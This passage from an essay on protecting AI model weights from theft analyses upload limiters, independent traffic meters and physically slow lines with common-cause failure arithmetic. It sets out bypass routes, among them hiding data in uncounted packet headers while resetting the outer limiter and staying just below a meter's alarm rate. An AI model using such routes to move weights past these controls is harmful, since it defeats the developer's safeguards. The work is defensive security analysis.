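If $\beta$ is 30%, the chance that both defences fail is about 3.5%, with 3% from shared causes and 0.49% from separate ones. Littlewood and Strigini give a more general formula, which multiplies the two defences' separate chances of failure and adds a covariance, a measure of how similar their weaknesses are. Here the product is 1% and the covariance is 2.5%. They note that in some software experiments the covariance was far larger than the product.

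| Share of the risk from shared causes | Two limiters | Three limiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The second limiter is worth having even if 30% of failures have shared causes, since it cuts the chance of failure by about two thirds. Reducing that share to 10% would help more than adding a third limiter, which would make very little difference.

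Nobody knows the right value of $\beta$ for limiters, and testing is unlikely to settle it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. A developer can still look for likely shared causes:

- Two suppliers may build on the same FPGA family, so a flaw like Starbleed would affect both.
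- They may use the same design tools, or buy the same ready-made Ethernet block.
- Both may work from a specification that doesn't say whether packet headers count toward the cap.
- The developer may search both designs with the same AI system. Google's and Anthropic's systems independently found the same firmware flaw, so even different AI systems may tend to notice, and miss, the same things.
- One power supply may feed both devices, so an intruder who controls it can reset them together.

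Two limiters can also fail together because of different flaws. If the inner one doesn't count headers and the outer one clears its count when it restarts, an intruder could hide data in the headers while restarting the outer device every minute. The formula includes such combinations, but a test that sends the same packets to both devices and looks for shared errors could miss them.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to be strong where the others are weak. A second FPGA counter from another company meets this standard only partly, because it could contain a similar counting mistake. A physically slow line would probably be a better second layer, because it doesn't rely on a counter. Even if the limiter in front of it failed completely, a line that can carry only 1 megabit per second would take 185 days to transfer a 2 TB file. However, raising the cap later would mean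 replacing equipment.

### A separate meter

A failed upload cap matters less if another system detects the traffic in time. The upload-limit proposal published by Redwood Research includes several separate monitors to do this. To stay simple, these could have no internet connection and show their readings on an attached screen that staff watch.

A traffic meter that guards model weights can be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices copying the traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the centre's upfront cost. Copying the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would add about 0.2% to 1.5%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also proposes monitoring the outside link, to check what a whole cluster is doing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that such taps usually analyse the content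 of messages, while limiting traffic requires measuring only its amount and rate. A meter that guards weights can therefore be much simpler than one that checks what the model is doing.

But the meter has to work quickly. *text compression can help secure model weights* notes that catching a thief afterwards doesn't help if they can take the entire model in one operation. If a thief bypassed the limiter on a 10 Gbit/s line and staff took ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the thief would have more than a third of a 2 TB file, or all of it if the file had been compressed 16-fold. A meter that cut the line automatically within a second would let out at most 1.25 GB, or 1% of the compressed file. On a line physically limited to 100 Mbit/s, copying the compressed file would take almost three hours, so staff would have time to act.

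The meter works as a second, looser cap, because a careful thief would stay just below the rate that triggers the alarm. If the cap is 100 kB/s and the alarm sounds at 200 kB/s, a thief who has defeated the limiter can still take the file in 116 days, or in seven days if it is compressed.

The meter also has to be independent of the limiter. If the meter's alarm travels over the servers' network, an intruder who controls that network can block it. If the meter takes its figures from the limiter's counter, it will repeat any mistake the counter makes.

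If two limiters have a 3.5% chance of both failing, and an independent meter stops 80% of the resulting thefts in time, the chance that an intruder on the servers gets the weights falls to 0.7%. The 80% is another invented number, and it would be much lower if the meter shared a chip or an administrator with the limiters.

### Can anything stop a determined state?

Some people with experience in high-security computing think that no practical set of measures could protect a file in daily use for two years from a state that had made stealing it a top priority. They expect companies to reject the most burdensome measures, such as complete isolation, and adopt weaker ones that the companies treat as equivalent. Experts disagree on how much protection is achievable. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security and reported occasional significant disagreements among them.

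The sceptics may well be right that a state would succeed eventually. But cost and delay still matter, partly because a thief has to stay hidden while the transfer continues. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance each day of discovering an intruder. The chance of remaining hidden for $t$ days is then

$$0.98^{t}.$$

A thief who bypasses the limiter completely needs only 27 minutes and will almost certainly finish. With a cap of 100 kB/s, the full transfer takes 231 days, and the thief's chance of finishing is under 1%. If the thief can compress the file 16-fold, the transfer takes 14 days and the chance rises to 75%. Lowering the cap to 10 kB/s would reduce the chance to about 5% even with the compression. The numbers are again invented, but they illustrate that delay helps much more if the developer is also looking for intruders.

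A long transfer also makes the stolen model less valuable, because the developer may have released a better one by the time the transfer ends. To exploit a flaw in the limiter, an attacker has to obtain one of the devices or its design, find the flaw, and test an attack without alerting the owner. A state with $1 billion could afford this, but many criminal groups could not.

The complaint about weaker substitutes is harder to answer. A developer could put a limit in a network switch's settings, describe it as hardware-enforced, and take less care over the servers behind it. If the limit had a 50% chance of containing a flaw an intruder could use, and the neglect doubled the chance that the intruder could take over the servers, the risk of theft would be the same as before the developer added the limit.
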